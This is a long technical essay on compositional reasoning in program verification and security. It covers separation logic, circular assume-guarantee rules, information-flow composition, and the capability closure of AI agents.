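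The rule does not apply directly to the two additions, since both processes need the cell that holds $x$. The usual solution is to protect the cell with a lock that has an invariant, here $x = a_1 + a_2$. A process that takes the lock also takes ownership of the cell, and has to restore the invariant before releasing the lock. Each process keeps half of the ownership of its own auxiliary variable, and the lock holds the other half. A process can read the variable with either half, but needs both to write to it. The second process therefore cannot change $a_1$, so the first process's assertion about $a_1$ is stable without a check. When both have finished, their assertions about $a_1$ and $a_2$, together with the invariant, give $x = 2$.

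Ownership would also have stopped the gatekeeper from approving both payments against one reading of the balance. If $b$ is now the address of the balance, ordinary logic lets a prover use the fact $b \mapsto 100$ repeatedly, but in separation logic $P$ does not generally imply $P * P$. The gatekeeper can therefore use the single cell to discharge the assumption of only one payment at a time. That payment returns $b \mapsto 40$, which is not enough for the next. In later type systems, the compiler enforces similar limits on what a program may use twice.

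O'Hearn described separation logic as suited to programs without *races* (unsynchronised access to the same memory) and rely-guarantee as suited to programs with them. Hayes and colleagues call this only superficially true. Their counterexample is a rely-guarantee development of Hugo Simpson's "four-slot" algorithm for passing data between processes, whose purpose is to avoid races on the slots. Logics such as RGSep and SAGL combine the approaches, so a proof can use ownership for private memory and rely-conditions for what the processes share.

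### What Iris proves

Iris is now among the most widely used descendants. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Aarhus University first released it in 2015, as a library for the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. It handles locks, programs that pass functions to one another, and memory shared in finer-grained ways than a lock allows. The RustBelt project used it to verify a large part of the type system of the programming language Rust and some of its standard libraries.

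*Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2026) concerns another common use, proving that concurrent operations on a data structure behave as if each happened at a single instant. For a bank, overlapping payments would leave the account in the same state as if they had been made one at a time in some order. Databases have a version of this problem in which the operations are whole transactions. Other versions of Iris cover distributed systems, the probability of error in randomised concurrent programs, and expected resource use. *Iris in Lean* (2026) brings the framework to another proof assistant, and *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation* (2026) examines whether such specifications still hold after a program is compiled.

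Experts may spend hours, and sometimes days, on one nontrivial lemma in these proofs, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), because they have to deal with every possible interleaving of the processes and get little guidance from the program text on what to try next. The paper uses Iris as its main test of whether AI coding agents can produce such proofs themselves. Rocq would still check each finished proof, but somebody has to make sure that the specification is the right one.

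## Circular assumptions between components, from 1981

In the rely-guarantee rule for parallel processes, each process's proof assumes what the other's proof establishes. Without a further condition, this circular reasoning would allow a proof of anything.

No such problem arises when only one component needs an assumption. Suppose an employer pays a salary of 100 on the first of every month, whatever else happens, and a budgeting agent keeps the account at 20 or more provided that the salary arrives. Together they keep the account at 20 or more. In general, if component $N$ guarantees $A$ unconditionally, and component $M$ guarantees $P$ under the assumption $A$, then $M$ and $N$ together guarantee $P$:

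$$\frac{\{\textit{true}\}\ N\ \{A\} \qquad \{A\}\ M\ \{P\}}{\{\textit{true}\}\ M \parallel N\ \{P\}}$$

The braces now contain properties of whole traces instead of single states, so $\{A\}\ M\ \{P\}$ means that every trace of $M$ with the property $A$ also has the property $P$. The rule is sound because every trace of the combined system is a trace of both components. It has $A$ because it is a trace of $N$, and therefore has $P$ because it is also a trace of $M$. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, compare $A$ to the intermediate assertion in Hoare's composition rule. In effect, the proof treats the components as a pipeline with $N$ upstream, even if they run side by side.

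A pipeline model fits poorly when two components keep responding to each other. For example, a sender may wait for an acknowledgement before it sends the next message, while the receiver waits for the message before it acknowledges anything. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a proof method for networks of processes in 1981, the same year that Jones introduced rely and guarantee conditions. According to Namjoshi and Trefler, both methods applied to invariants and termination. In 1985 Amir Pnueli, who had earlier brought temporal logic into program verification, proposed rules for safety properties and more general rules that also covered liveness.

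### Two processes that copy each other

The obvious circular rule gives each component the other's guarantee as its assumption:

$$\frac{\{B\}\ M\ \{A\} \qquad \{A\}\ N\ \{B\}}{\{\textit{true}\}\ M \parallel N\ \{A \wedge B\}}$$

This rule is unsound. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) gives a short counterexample in which $M$ and $N$ can do anything and $A$ and $B$ are the same property. Two agents with unrestricted access to an account both satisfy "if the balance never falls below 20, it never falls below 20", but they can still empty the account.

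But some circular arguments work. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a single pair of processes to show the difference between those that work and those that don't. Two variables, $x$ and $y$, start at 0. One process repeatedly sets $x$ to the current value of $y$, and the other repeatedly sets $y$ to the current value of $x$.

Suppose the first contract is that $x$ always equals 0 if $y$ always does, and the second is the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Both processes satisfy their contracts, and the circular conclusion that both variables stay at 0 is true. Now suppose instead that the contracts are that $x$ eventually becomes 1 if $y$ does, and vice versa. The same processes satisfy these contracts too, but the circular conclusion that both variables eventually become 1 is false, because they stay at 0 forever.

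In the first case, any trace that violates the conclusion has a first step at which a variable leaves 0. The process that took this step broke its own contract, because the other variable had been 0 until then. Violations in the second case, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", have no such step. Similarly, two firms that each promise to pay once the other has paid can both keep their promise forever without either paying.

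### Holding one step longer

The argument about the first bad step works only if each guarantee holds at least one step longer than its assumption. If the contracts only required $x$ to be 0 for as long as $y$ is, and vice versa, both variables could switch to 1 in the same step. Neither process would break its contract, because each assumption would fail at the same moment as the guarantee.

Abadi and Lamport therefore write contracts with an operator that I will render here as $E \overset{+}{\rhd} M$, where $E$ is the assumption about the environment and $M$ the component's guarantee. A trace satisfies it if two conditions hold. First, if $E$ holds for the whole trace, so does $M$. Second,

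$$\text{for every } n \ge 0:\quad E \text{ holds for the first } n \text{ states} \ \Rightarrow\ M \text{ holds for the first } n+1 \text{ states}$$

When $n = 0$, the guarantee must hold in the first state with nothing assumed, so both variables in the copying example start at 0. If both are 0 for the first $n$ states, each contract requires its component's variable to be 0 in the next state. By induction, both variables are always 0.

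The earlier *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) used plain implication, so the contract was "$E$ implies $M$" for the whole trace. Under that definition, a budgeting agent could overdraw the account in March and still satisfy its contract if the employer missed a salary payment in June. No real program can exploit this, since it would have to predict in March that the employer will miss the June payment. Abadi and Lamport later changed the definition because the stronger form gave them simpler and stronger composition rules.

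If no step can break both the assumption and the guarantee, a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does also holds one step longer. This is true when each step changes the outputs of only one component, but that condition is an easily overlooked assumption. Abadi and Lamport join two queues, each with room for $N$ items, and want to prove that they behave like one queue with room for $2N + 1$ (the channel between them holds the extra item). When they describe the large queue as changing one output at a time, the proof fails, because the small queues' contracts allow the first queue to accept an item in the same step in which the second delivers one, and the large queue's contract does not. The proof works only with an added assumption, found in neither small queue's contract, that different components never change their outputs simultaneously.

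Hardware models often have the delay built in. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state, so an input cannot affect it until the next step. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) describes synchronous and asynchronous components in a single model designed to support assume-guarantee proofs. Maier points out that in models of this kind, the definition of composition has a hidden condition that only compatible components may be combined. Moore machines are compatible if they have no output variable in common.

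### The composition theorem

For a closed system, which has no outside environment, Abadi and Lamport's theorem lets a prover combine the contracts $E_i \overset{+}{\rhd} M_i$ after checking two things. First, the safety parts of all the guarantees $M_i$ must together imply every assumption $E_i$. Second, the guarantees must together imply the property wanted for the whole system, and their safety parts must together imply that property's safety part. The safety part of a property is the strongest safety property that follows from it, and it rules out only those finite beginnings after which the property can no longer hold.

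In the copying example with zeros, each process's guarantee is a safety property identical to the other's assumption, so the first check succeeds. The guarantee "$y$ eventually becomes 1" has an empty safety part, because no finite beginning makes it impossible. That leaves nothing from which to derive the assumption, so the check correctly fails.

Another version of the theorem covers replacing abstract components with more detailed ones. Abadi and Lamport illustrate it with two processes that compute a greatest common divisor. The first subtracts $b$ from $a$ whenever $a > b$, and the second subtracts $a$ from $b$ whenever $b > a$. Starting from 12 and 8, they reach 4 and 4. In a more realistic program, the first process copies $b$ into a private variable, then compares, then subtracts. This process does not implement the abstract one by itself, because $b$ could change after it is copied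 and the process might then subtract an outdated value. It does implement the abstract one under the assumption that $b$ stays the same while $a > b$. The second process satisfies this assumption because it acts only when $b > a$.

A prover can read this last fact off the *abstract* description of the second process, without reasoning about the two detailed programs together. This is how the method saves work, though Lamport later argued in *Composition* that it tends to make proofs harder.

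### A circular rule for liveness

In real systems, liveness properties sometimes depend on each other. In a processor with several execution units, an instruction in one unit may need a result from another, and later the dependence may run the other way. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, found a rule for such cases by stating when each property may be assumed.

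The rule proves a collection of properties, each of which should hold at every time $t$. To prove $p$ at time $t$, one may assume any property in the collection, including $p$ itself, up to time $t - 1$. One may assume a property up to time $t$ only if it comes before $p$ in some fixed order that has no infinite descending chains. Let $\Delta_p$ be the properties assumed at earlier times, $\Theta_p$ those also assumed at time $t$, and $\Gamma$ whatever the prover has established separately. The obligation for each $p$ is

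$$\Gamma \Rightarrow \neg\big(\Delta_p\ \mathrm{U}\ (\Theta_p \wedge \neg p)\big)$$

where U means "until". In words, it never happens that everything in $\Delta_p$ has held up to now, everything in $\Theta_p$ holds now, and $p$ fails. To see why the rule is sound, suppose that some property in the collection does fail. Take the first time at which this happens and, among the properties that fail then, one that is lowest in the order. Everything its proof assumed was true, so it can't have failed. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, checked the rule's soundness with the theorem prover PVS.

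The rule covers liveness because $p$ can be a statement about the future, such as "an invoice issued at time $t$ eventually gets paid". The induction then runs over the times at which invoices are issued, however long the payments take. Suppose two firms each pay a month's invoice once the other has paid the previous month's. If both pay the first invoice unconditionally, they will eventually pay all of them. But if each waits for the other to pay the same month's invoice, the induction has no earlier payment to rely on. Similarly, the rule doesn't prove that $x$ and $y$ eventually become 1, because at time 0 there is no earlier time to assume anything about, and a process that only copies $y$ cannot produce a 1 by itself.

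McMillan applied the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which processors use to execute instructions out of order. Each instruction waits in a reservation station for its operands, which may be results of other instructions. He had to prove that operands eventually arrive and that results eventually come back, and each lemma depends on the other. An instruction that produces an operand enters the machine at least one time unit before the instruction that consumes it. So the proof that operands arrive for an instruction entering at time $t$ assumes only that results come back for instructions that entered by $t - 1$. The proof that results come back can assume operand arrival without a delay, because one delay in each cycle of dependencies is enough.

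This left five problems for a model checker, a program that exhaustively examines a finite system's states. The largest had 20 state variables, and the whole verification took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The verification covers any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units, but it assumes that the circuits that choose between waiting instructions are fair.

### True conclusions the rules cannot reach

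A sound rule may still fail to prove things that are true. Namjoshi and Trefler, who first published their results in 2000, give an example with two processes that juggle four tokens. Process 1 has hands $l_1$ and $r_1$, process 2 has $l_2$ and $r_2$, and all four start full. At every step $l_1$ takes what was in $r_2$, $r_1$ takes what was in $l_1$, $l_2$ takes what was in $r_1$, and $r_2$ takes what was in $l_2$. Each hand always takes from a full one, so all four stay full.

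McMillan's rule cannot prove that $l_1$ and $l_2$ stay full from those two properties alone, because the next content of $l_1$ depends on $r_2$, which neither property mentions. The account that permits a single payment of 60 had a similar problem, because "the balance is at least 20" was true but too weak to serve as the only assumption in its own proof.

Namjoshi and Trefler's repair is to let the prover add a helper assertion for each process. Write $q \rhd p$ if, at every moment, $p$ holds provided that $q$ has held at all earlier moments. To prove that $g_1$ and $g_2$ always hold under an outside assumption $f$, one chooses helpers $h_1$ and $h_2$ and proves

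$$\{f\}\ M_1\ \{(h_2 \wedge g_2) \rhd ((h_2 \Rightarrow g_1) \wedge h_1)\}$$

$$\{f\}\ M_2\ \{(h_1 \wedge g_1) \rhd ((h_1 \Rightarrow g_2) \wedge h_2)\}$$

At each moment, both helpers follow from what held earlier, and each process can then use the other's current helper to establish its own $g$. For the jugglers, "$r_1$ is full" and "$r_2$ is full" work as helpers.

This rule is complete: suitable helpers exist whenever the conclusion is true. If $f$ mentions only variables that the two processes share, the helpers can be limited to those variables too. Completeness is of limited help, though, because the helpers in its proof describe everything a process can do as seen from outside. A good interface makes that description short, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a short one. Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn any proof by this rule into a non-circular one, and back again, using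 the first process's entire conditional guarantee as the intermediate assertion. So circularity isn't essential, although it often matches how designers think about components that exchange signals.

### Maier's theorem

Could a cleverer condition make a circular rule work without helpers? Maier treats components and properties alike as sets of traces, much as later theories of contracts do with assumptions and guarantees. The traces of two components together are those that both allow. He considers rules with premises, a conclusion and a side condition that blocks the unsound cases, and defines three features:

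- A rule is *sound* if the conclusion is true whenever the premises and the side condition are.
- It is *complete* if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are, so that it never blocks a valid inference.
- It is *compositional* if neither the premises nor the side condition involves both components at once. The side condition can combine any fixed number of tests on the components, but each test must concern one component and have finitely many possible results.

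Maier proved that no circular rule has all three features, provided that traces can contain at least two different kinds of event.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose an account pays out only if two directors sign on the same day, and each director only ever signs on one particular day. We want to prove that no payment ever goes out, which is true exactly when the two days differ. The circular premises don't help, because "if no payment ever goes out, no payment ever goes out" is true of any director. The side condition must therefore hold exactly when the days differ. Suppose it depends on ten yes-or-no tests of each director. These have only 1,024 possible patterns of results, so among the first 1,025 days, two must give the same pattern for the second director, say days 3 and 700. If the first director signs on day 3, the side condition gives the same result whether the second signs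 on day 700, which is harmless, or on day 3, which triggers a payment. It therefore either allows an unsound inference or blocks a valid one.

Knowing which day each director signs would settle the matter, but there are infinitely many possible days. Namjoshi and Trefler's helpers provide this information. For example, "the first director signs only on day 3" and "the second signs only on day 700" together prove that no payment goes out. Their result is compatible with Maier's because the prover can choose helpers to fit the components at hand. Maier describes a trade-off in which the components are simpler but the proof is harder to find. If different people wrote the certificates at different times, someone would have to go back to the components to find the missing helper.

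### Shields for agents that act together

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies circular contracts to agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A *shield* removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. With several agents, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do at the same moment.

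Adalat and colleagues' introductory example has the same structure as the two payments of 60 from a balance of 100. Each of two agents can pay or wait, and the only unsafe combination is that both pay. If each agent's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must always wait. A central shield could let one agent pay, but it would have to control both agents as they run. Adalat and colleagues instead give each agent an obligation. If agent 2 is obliged never to pay, agent 1 can safely pay.

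A contract in their sense is a list of such obligations, one for each agent, and all of them are safety properties. Each agent may assume that the others meet theirs. Adalat and colleagues *certify* a contract if it passes two tests:

1. The obligations together imply the safety property required of the whole system.
2. The starting state lies in the *winning region*, a set of states from which the agents can keep every obligation indefinitely.

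The algorithm computes the winning region by elimination. Each state records the situation in the environment and how far each obligation has progressed. The algorithm starts with all states and deletes those in which an obligation is already broken. It then repeatedly deletes any state where it can't find a non-empty set of actions for each agent such that every combination of choices from those sets leads to a remaining state. It stops when there is nothing left to delete, which must happen because there are finitely many states.

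For each remaining state $s$, the algorithm fixes one such set $R^i(s)$ for each agent $i$. These sets are the shields, and the admitted joint actions are all the combinations they allow:

$$\mathrm{Adm}(s) = R^1(s) \times \cdots \times R^n(s)$$

In the payment example, agent 1's set is {pay, wait} and agent 2's is {wait}. Neither needs to know what the other is choosing.

By the soundness theorem, if the agents take only admitted joint actions, they never leave the winning region, so every obligation and the safety property of the whole system hold. The proof is again by induction on time. The system starts in the region by the second test, and if it is there at time $t$, every admitted joint action keeps it there at $t + 1$. An earlier method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling required an order in which each agent could rely only on those before it, which amounts to the non-circular rule.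 Certifying all the obligations at once makes the order unnecessary.

In one of the six simulated tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. Without contracts, the runner's shield must allow for the holders walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If a contract obliges each holder to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through. In tasks where ordinary separate shields were possible, contract shields earned more reward and approached the performance of a central shield. But the search for contracts took a lot of computation, examining up to 12,001 candidates and certifying up to 390 in the largest cases.

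The guarantee depends on a finite model that captures every relevant outcome of an action, and each agent must be able to work out its own set from what it observes. Only the execution is decentralised. The certification is not compositional in Maier's sense, because the algorithm examines the agents' joint actions.

The agents can also switch between certified contracts while they learn, but the safety theorem covers switches only between episodes, when the environment resets. This limit matters in the payment example, where agent 2 never pays under one certified contract and agent 1 never pays under another. If agent 1 follows the first contract while agent 2 follows the second, both may pay, and the balance falls to minus 20.

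## Information flow and combined permissions, from 1987

In the overdraft, the second payment ran from a balance that its certificate did not cover. Connected components can also fail when every assumption holds and every component meets its guarantee, because some guarantees do not carry over to the whole system. Daryl McCullough found the classic case in computer security. His *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) examine systems that each protect secret information on their own but leak it when connected.

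On a computer whose users have different clearances, "high" users may handle secrets and "low" users may not. Each input and output is high or low according to its user, and low users should learn nothing about the high inputs. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer made this precise as *noninterference*, which requires the low outputs to stay the same when all the high inputs are deleted from a run. Their definition works only for deterministic systems, in which the inputs determine the outputs. For other systems, such as concurrent ones, Sutherland proposed *deducibility security*, which requires every possible low observation to be compatible with every possible sequence of high inputs.

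### Two secure systems that leak together

*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a small counterexample. System A receives secret messages and can also send them at any time. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then "odd" or "even", according to the total number of secret messages it received and sent before the stop. A is secure on its own because, whatever it received, it may have sent one more message, so both announcements are always possible. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal from outside, and it is also secure.

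Now connect them, so that each system's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" also stops B. Let $s$ be the number of messages that pass between them before the stop, and let $j$ and $k$ be the numbers that A and B receive from outside. A announces whether $j + s$ is odd, and B whether $k + s$ is. The difference is

$$(j + s) - (k + s) = j - k$$

If one system announces "odd" and the other "even", then $j - k$ is odd, so a low user who hears both learns that at least one secret message came in from outside. Each system hid its high inputs behind the unknown number $s$, but both used the same $s$. Two colleagues would make the same mistake if each published their salary plus the same random number, because subtracting one figure from the other gives the difference between their salaries.

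McCullough's remedy was a stronger property called *restrictiveness*. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) presents it as a property that holds for a whole system whenever it holds for the parts. The definition divides a system's state into a low part and a high part, and two states are equivalent if their low parts agree. A high input may not change the low part. Inputs that look the same to a low user must lead from equivalent states to equivalent states, and any output from one of two equivalent states must have a counterpart from the other that looks the same to that user.

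System B fails this test. Suppose two runs of B differ only in one secret message just before the stop. The test requires their states to be equivalent, but after the stop one run has to output "odd" and the other "even", and B can no longer send another message. System A passes because it controls when it stops, so it can send one more message first.

### Secrecy depends on the traces that did not happen

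Safety and liveness properties compose under the conditions in Abadi and Lamport's theorem. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) explains why the theorem does not cover secrecy. Safety and liveness properties concern each trace separately, so removing some of a system's traces can never break them, but it can break secrecy.

Removing traces can break secrecy. If a system permits every combination of high and low behaviour, a low user learns nothing about the high inputs. If the system is then restricted to the traces in which each low output repeats the previous high input, a low user learns every secret, even though the secure system allowed all of those traces. Secrecy is therefore a property of the whole set of traces, because what a low user can infer from one trace depends on which others were possible.

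Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, turn this into a definition. For a trace $\tau$ of a system $S$, they collect all the traces that look the same to a low user:

$$\mathrm{LLES}(\tau, S) = \{\sigma \in \mathrm{traces}(S) : \sigma|_L = \tau|_L\}$$

Here $\sigma|_L$ is $\sigma$ with its high events removed. A security property is a condition that every such set must meet, such as containing a trace for each possible sequence of high inputs.

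Connecting two systems removes traces, because a trace of the combined system has to fit both of them. In McCullough's example, A can announce "odd" without outside input if $s$ is odd, and B can announce "even" without outside input if $s$ is even. Since $s$ can't be both, the combined system has no trace in which both announcements occur without outside input.

### Which connections preserve secrecy

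McLean describes each secrecy property as a requirement that, given one or two traces of a system, a certain mixture of them also be possible. If two systems share one of the four properties in the table and are placed side by side without being connected, the combined system has that property too. The results differ when the systems are connected.

| Property | What must also be a possible trace | One feeds the other | Each feeds the other |
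|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | The high events of any trace with the low events of any other | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Any trace without its high events | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | The high inputs of any trace with the low events of any other, and some choice of high outputs | Survives | Can fail |
| Generalized noninference | Any trace without its high inputs, and some choice of high outputs | Survives | Can fail |

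Another of McCullough's examples, which McLean analyses, shows how feedback can cause a leak. Each of two systems answers every secret message with another secret message. When a public "cancel" signal arrives, a system with no message waiting may report "nothing to cancel", and we can assume that it does so half the time. If each system's answers go to the other, a single secret message starts an endless exchange, so one system is always holding a message when the signal arrives. The two systems therefore never both report "nothing to cancel", as they would a quarter of the time without secret input. McLean calculates that this leaks about 0.17 bits per symbol, even if each system alone is so fast that it leaks nothing.

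Separability is preserved under feedback, but it doesn't allow low events to affect high ones, so even a secret log of public activity would violate it. Zakinthinos and Lee's *perfect security property* permits such a log and is also preserved under feedback. They prove that any weaker property lets information flow from high users to low ones. All of these properties consider only which traces are possible, so a system can satisfy them and still leak information through the probabilities of its traces.

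Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) gives a common explanation for many of the known results. To show that a system hides a secret event, one inserts the event into a trace or deletes it, then repairs the trace using events that are neither visible to low users nor confidential. The result must be a possible trace that looks the same to a low user. When two systems are connected, a repair in one may use an event that it shares with the other. In the odd-and-even example, A repairs its count by sending one more message, which changes B's count. B can repair that only by sending a message to A, which changes A's count again, so the repairs never end.

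Mantel proves that the repairs fit together if no event serves for repairs in both systems and one of these conditions holds:

- Neither system's repairs use shared events.
- Only one system's repairs use shared events, and the other system can absorb an extra secret event.
- Both systems' repairs use shared events and both can absorb extra secret events. In addition, when an extra secret event comes just before certain visible ones, any repair between the two must use no shared event.

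The last condition stops the back-and-forth before a low user sees anything. Mantel uses it to construct a property weaker than the established property of forward correctability, and shows that the weaker property still holds under every kind of connection. He also shows that a component satisfies most of these properties automatically if it handles no secrets or produces nothing visible to low users, so a designer can concentrate the proofs on components that handle secrets and also produce output low users can see.

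### A definition built to compose

Cryptographers had a similar problem with protocols. A sealed-bid scheme may hide every bid and still let a rival submit a bid related to someone else's without knowing the original amount. Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) solves this by building composition into the definition of security.

Canetti compares a protocol $\pi$ with an ideal version $F$, in which a perfectly trustworthy party does the job. For an auction, this party would collect the bids and open them all together. An environment $Z$ supplies the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker $\mathcal{A}$ on the real protocol, there is a simulated attacker $\mathcal{S}$ on the ideal version such that no efficient environment can tell the two situations apart:

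$$\forall \mathcal{A}\ \exists \mathcal{S}\ \forall Z:\quad \mathrm{Exec}(\pi, \mathcal{A}, Z) \approx \mathrm{Exec}(F, \mathcal{S}, Z)$$

The sign $\approx$ means that $Z$ has only a negligible chance of detecting a difference. Any larger protocol that relies on $F$ can then use $\pi$ instead, because the larger protocol and everything around it form one possible environment $Z$, which would have detected any noticeable difference.

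Unlike a proof under a rely-condition, Canetti's definition covers every efficient environment. This leaves almost no assumptions to prove later, but it makes some tasks impossible. In 2001 Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that two parties cannot build a digital sealed envelope that meets this definition without help such as a random string they both trust, but that string is itself an assumption. The basic theorem also requires that separate runs of a protocol share no state, so using one string for many runs needs a further proof.

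### Permissions that combine

Connecting McCullough's systems removed possible traces, whereas pooling AI agents' permissions adds possible actions. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an agent by its set of *capabilities*, such as reading files or booking flights, and adds rules of the form $S \to T$, meaning that any agent with all the capabilities in $S$ also has those in $T$. In the paper's example of a trip to Paris, the agent can offer a discounted package only once it can book the flight, book the hotel and arrange insurance.

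To find everything that a set $A$ makes available, called its *closure*, one starts with $A$, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats until nothing new appears:

$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{\,T : S \to T \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\,\}$$

An efficient program counts the conditions still missing for each rule and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules of at most $k$ conditions each, this takes time proportional to $n + mk$. Spera calls a set safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

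The counterexample has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which only $f$ is forbidden, and the single rule $\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$. For example, $u_1$ could be reading private files, $u_2$ sending data to the outside, and $f$ the ability to send private files to the outside. The closures are

$$cl(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad cl(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad cl(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

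Two agents with one capability each can be safe separately but unsafe together. This can't happen if every rule has only one condition, because then anything the two agents can reach together is something at least one of them can reach alone.

Spera writes that this failure "is not a new mathematical observation" and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. He claims that its application to AI agents is new. The practical lesson is to compute the closure of the combined set before allowing the agents to work together.

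Two of his further theorems are wrong, though neither affects the counterexample. He claims that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set is *minimally* unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe whichever capability is removed. But for a set of $r$ capabilities, $r + 1$ closure computations are enough, one for the whole set and one for each capability left out. Listing all the minimally unsafe sets can take a long time, because there can be so many. If a forbidden capability needs twenty ingredients and either of two capabilities can supply each, there are over a million. He also claims that adding a capability to a larger set never makes more new capabilities available than adding it to a smaller one. In his own example, adding $u_2$ to nothing makes one capability available, whereas adding it to $u_1$ makes two available.

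The model also doesn't represent quantities. Two agents that can each make a payment of 60 have the same combined capabilities as one such agent, so the closure can't be used to detect that two payments would overdraw the account.

Spera examined 900 recorded agent tasks from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, to estimate how common rules with several conditions are in practice. He found at least one such dependency in 42.6% of the tasks (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). For ToolBench, an automatic rule inferred the dependencies, and two people who labelled a sample by hand largely agreed with each other. One team processed both collections, and a planned replication on two more was still pending. The figure is also a poor measure of danger, since most tasks that need several tools at once are harmless, such as booking a trip.

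### How often two acceptable skills make a risky pair

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for risky combinations of skills in ClawHub, a public registry. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to extend an AI agent. An agent with several skills installed can typically combine their capabilities in one session.

Wang and colleagues downloaded 1,520 of the 5,128 skills their program found in the registry. A scanner checked each for eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over a network and accessing credentials. The researchers also listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 individually contained none of these combinations. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of them, or 22.25%, the two skills together contained a forbidden combination.

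The scanner searches for patterns in a skill's code and description, so it can wrongly flag a pair when a skill only mentions a capability it doesn't have. To check the flags, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models first judged each case, and a person made the final decision. After weighting by how often each combination occurs, they estimate that 18.2% of flagged cases are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. One pair can match several combinations. Assuming that a pair's matches are all valid or all invalid, they estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. Without that assumption, the upper limit is 6.78%.

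Even a pair that passed this review has not caused harm. For harm to occur, someone would have to install both skills, the software would have to let the agent use them together without isolation or a confirmation step, and the agent would have to act on the combination. The percentages refer to all possible pairs in the sample, but users may install risky pairs more or less often than others. The scanner can also miss risks that need three skills or that fall outside the ten combinations it checks.

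## Type systems that track what has been used up, from 1987

Spera's closure doesn't count how often agents use a capability, and ordinary logic doesn't count how often a proof uses a premise. If $A$ is true, then "$A$ and $A$" is true, so a proof can use $A$ any number of times. This is right for facts, since "the account held 100 at noon" stays true no matter how many conclusions people draw from it. But suppose a coffee costs one coin and a tea costs one coin. From "I have a coin", ordinary logic derives "I have a coffee and a tea", although one coin can't buy both.

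The gatekeeper approved two payments of 60 because it relied on the premise "the balance is at least 80" twice, even though the first payment had used it up.

### Premises that a proof consumes

Girard (1987) introduced *linear logic*, in which a proof consumes its premises. Write $\Gamma \vdash B$ for "$B$ follows from the premises $\Gamma$". Ordinary logic has two rules so obvious that people rarely mention them:

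$$\frac{\Gamma, A, A \vdash B}{\Gamma, A \vdash B}\ \text{(contraction)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma \vdash B}{\Gamma, A \vdash B}\ \text{(weakening)}$$

Contraction lets a proof that needs $A$ twice use a single $A$. Weakening lets a proof ignore a premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006), Girard's logic allows these rules only for formulas marked with "!". He pronounced the mark "of course".

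Linear logic also has its own "if", $A \multimap B$, which means that one can use up an $A$ to get a $B$, and its own "and", $A \otimes B$, which means that one has both at once. The drinks machine is then $!(\mathit{coin} \multimap \mathit{coffee})$ and $!(\mathit{coin} \multimap \mathit{tea})$, where the $!$ means that it can sell any number of drinks. The coin has no $!$, so a proof of $\mathit{coffee} \otimes \mathit{tea}$ needs two coins. Separation logic later treated memory cells much like these coins.

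### Values that a program can use only once

*Linear Types can Change the World!* (Wadler, 1990) brought the idea to programming. A *type* describes what kind of value a variable holds, and a compiler can check types before the program runs. A variable with a *linear type* must be used exactly once. One attraction was efficiency, because a program with only one reference to a large array can overwrite the array in place without affecting any other part of the program.

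An *affine type* is slightly looser and lets a program use a value at most once. Rust works this way for most values. Each value has one owner, and passing it to a function transfers ownership, so the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. Rust also lets a function borrow a value without taking ownership.

An affine type, which lets a value be used at most once, is enough for a permission to spend, because an agent that discards the permission only spends less. It is too weak for a duty, such as an invoice that the agent must settle, because it lets the agent discard the invoice without settling it.

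### Adding up the uses

Many values in a program are harmless to copy, so a practical language needs to mix the two kinds. Conor McBride (2016) and Robert Atkey (2018) developed *quantitative type theory*, which labels each variable with a *multiplicity*. *Idris 2* (2021) describes a programming language built on it, with three multiplicities:

- 0: the program does not use the variable at run time, though types may still mention it.
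- 1: the program uses it exactly once.
- $\omega$: the program may use it any number of times.

A compiler works out these numbers by adding. Leaving aside types that mention values, the rule for applying a function $f$ to an argument $a$ is

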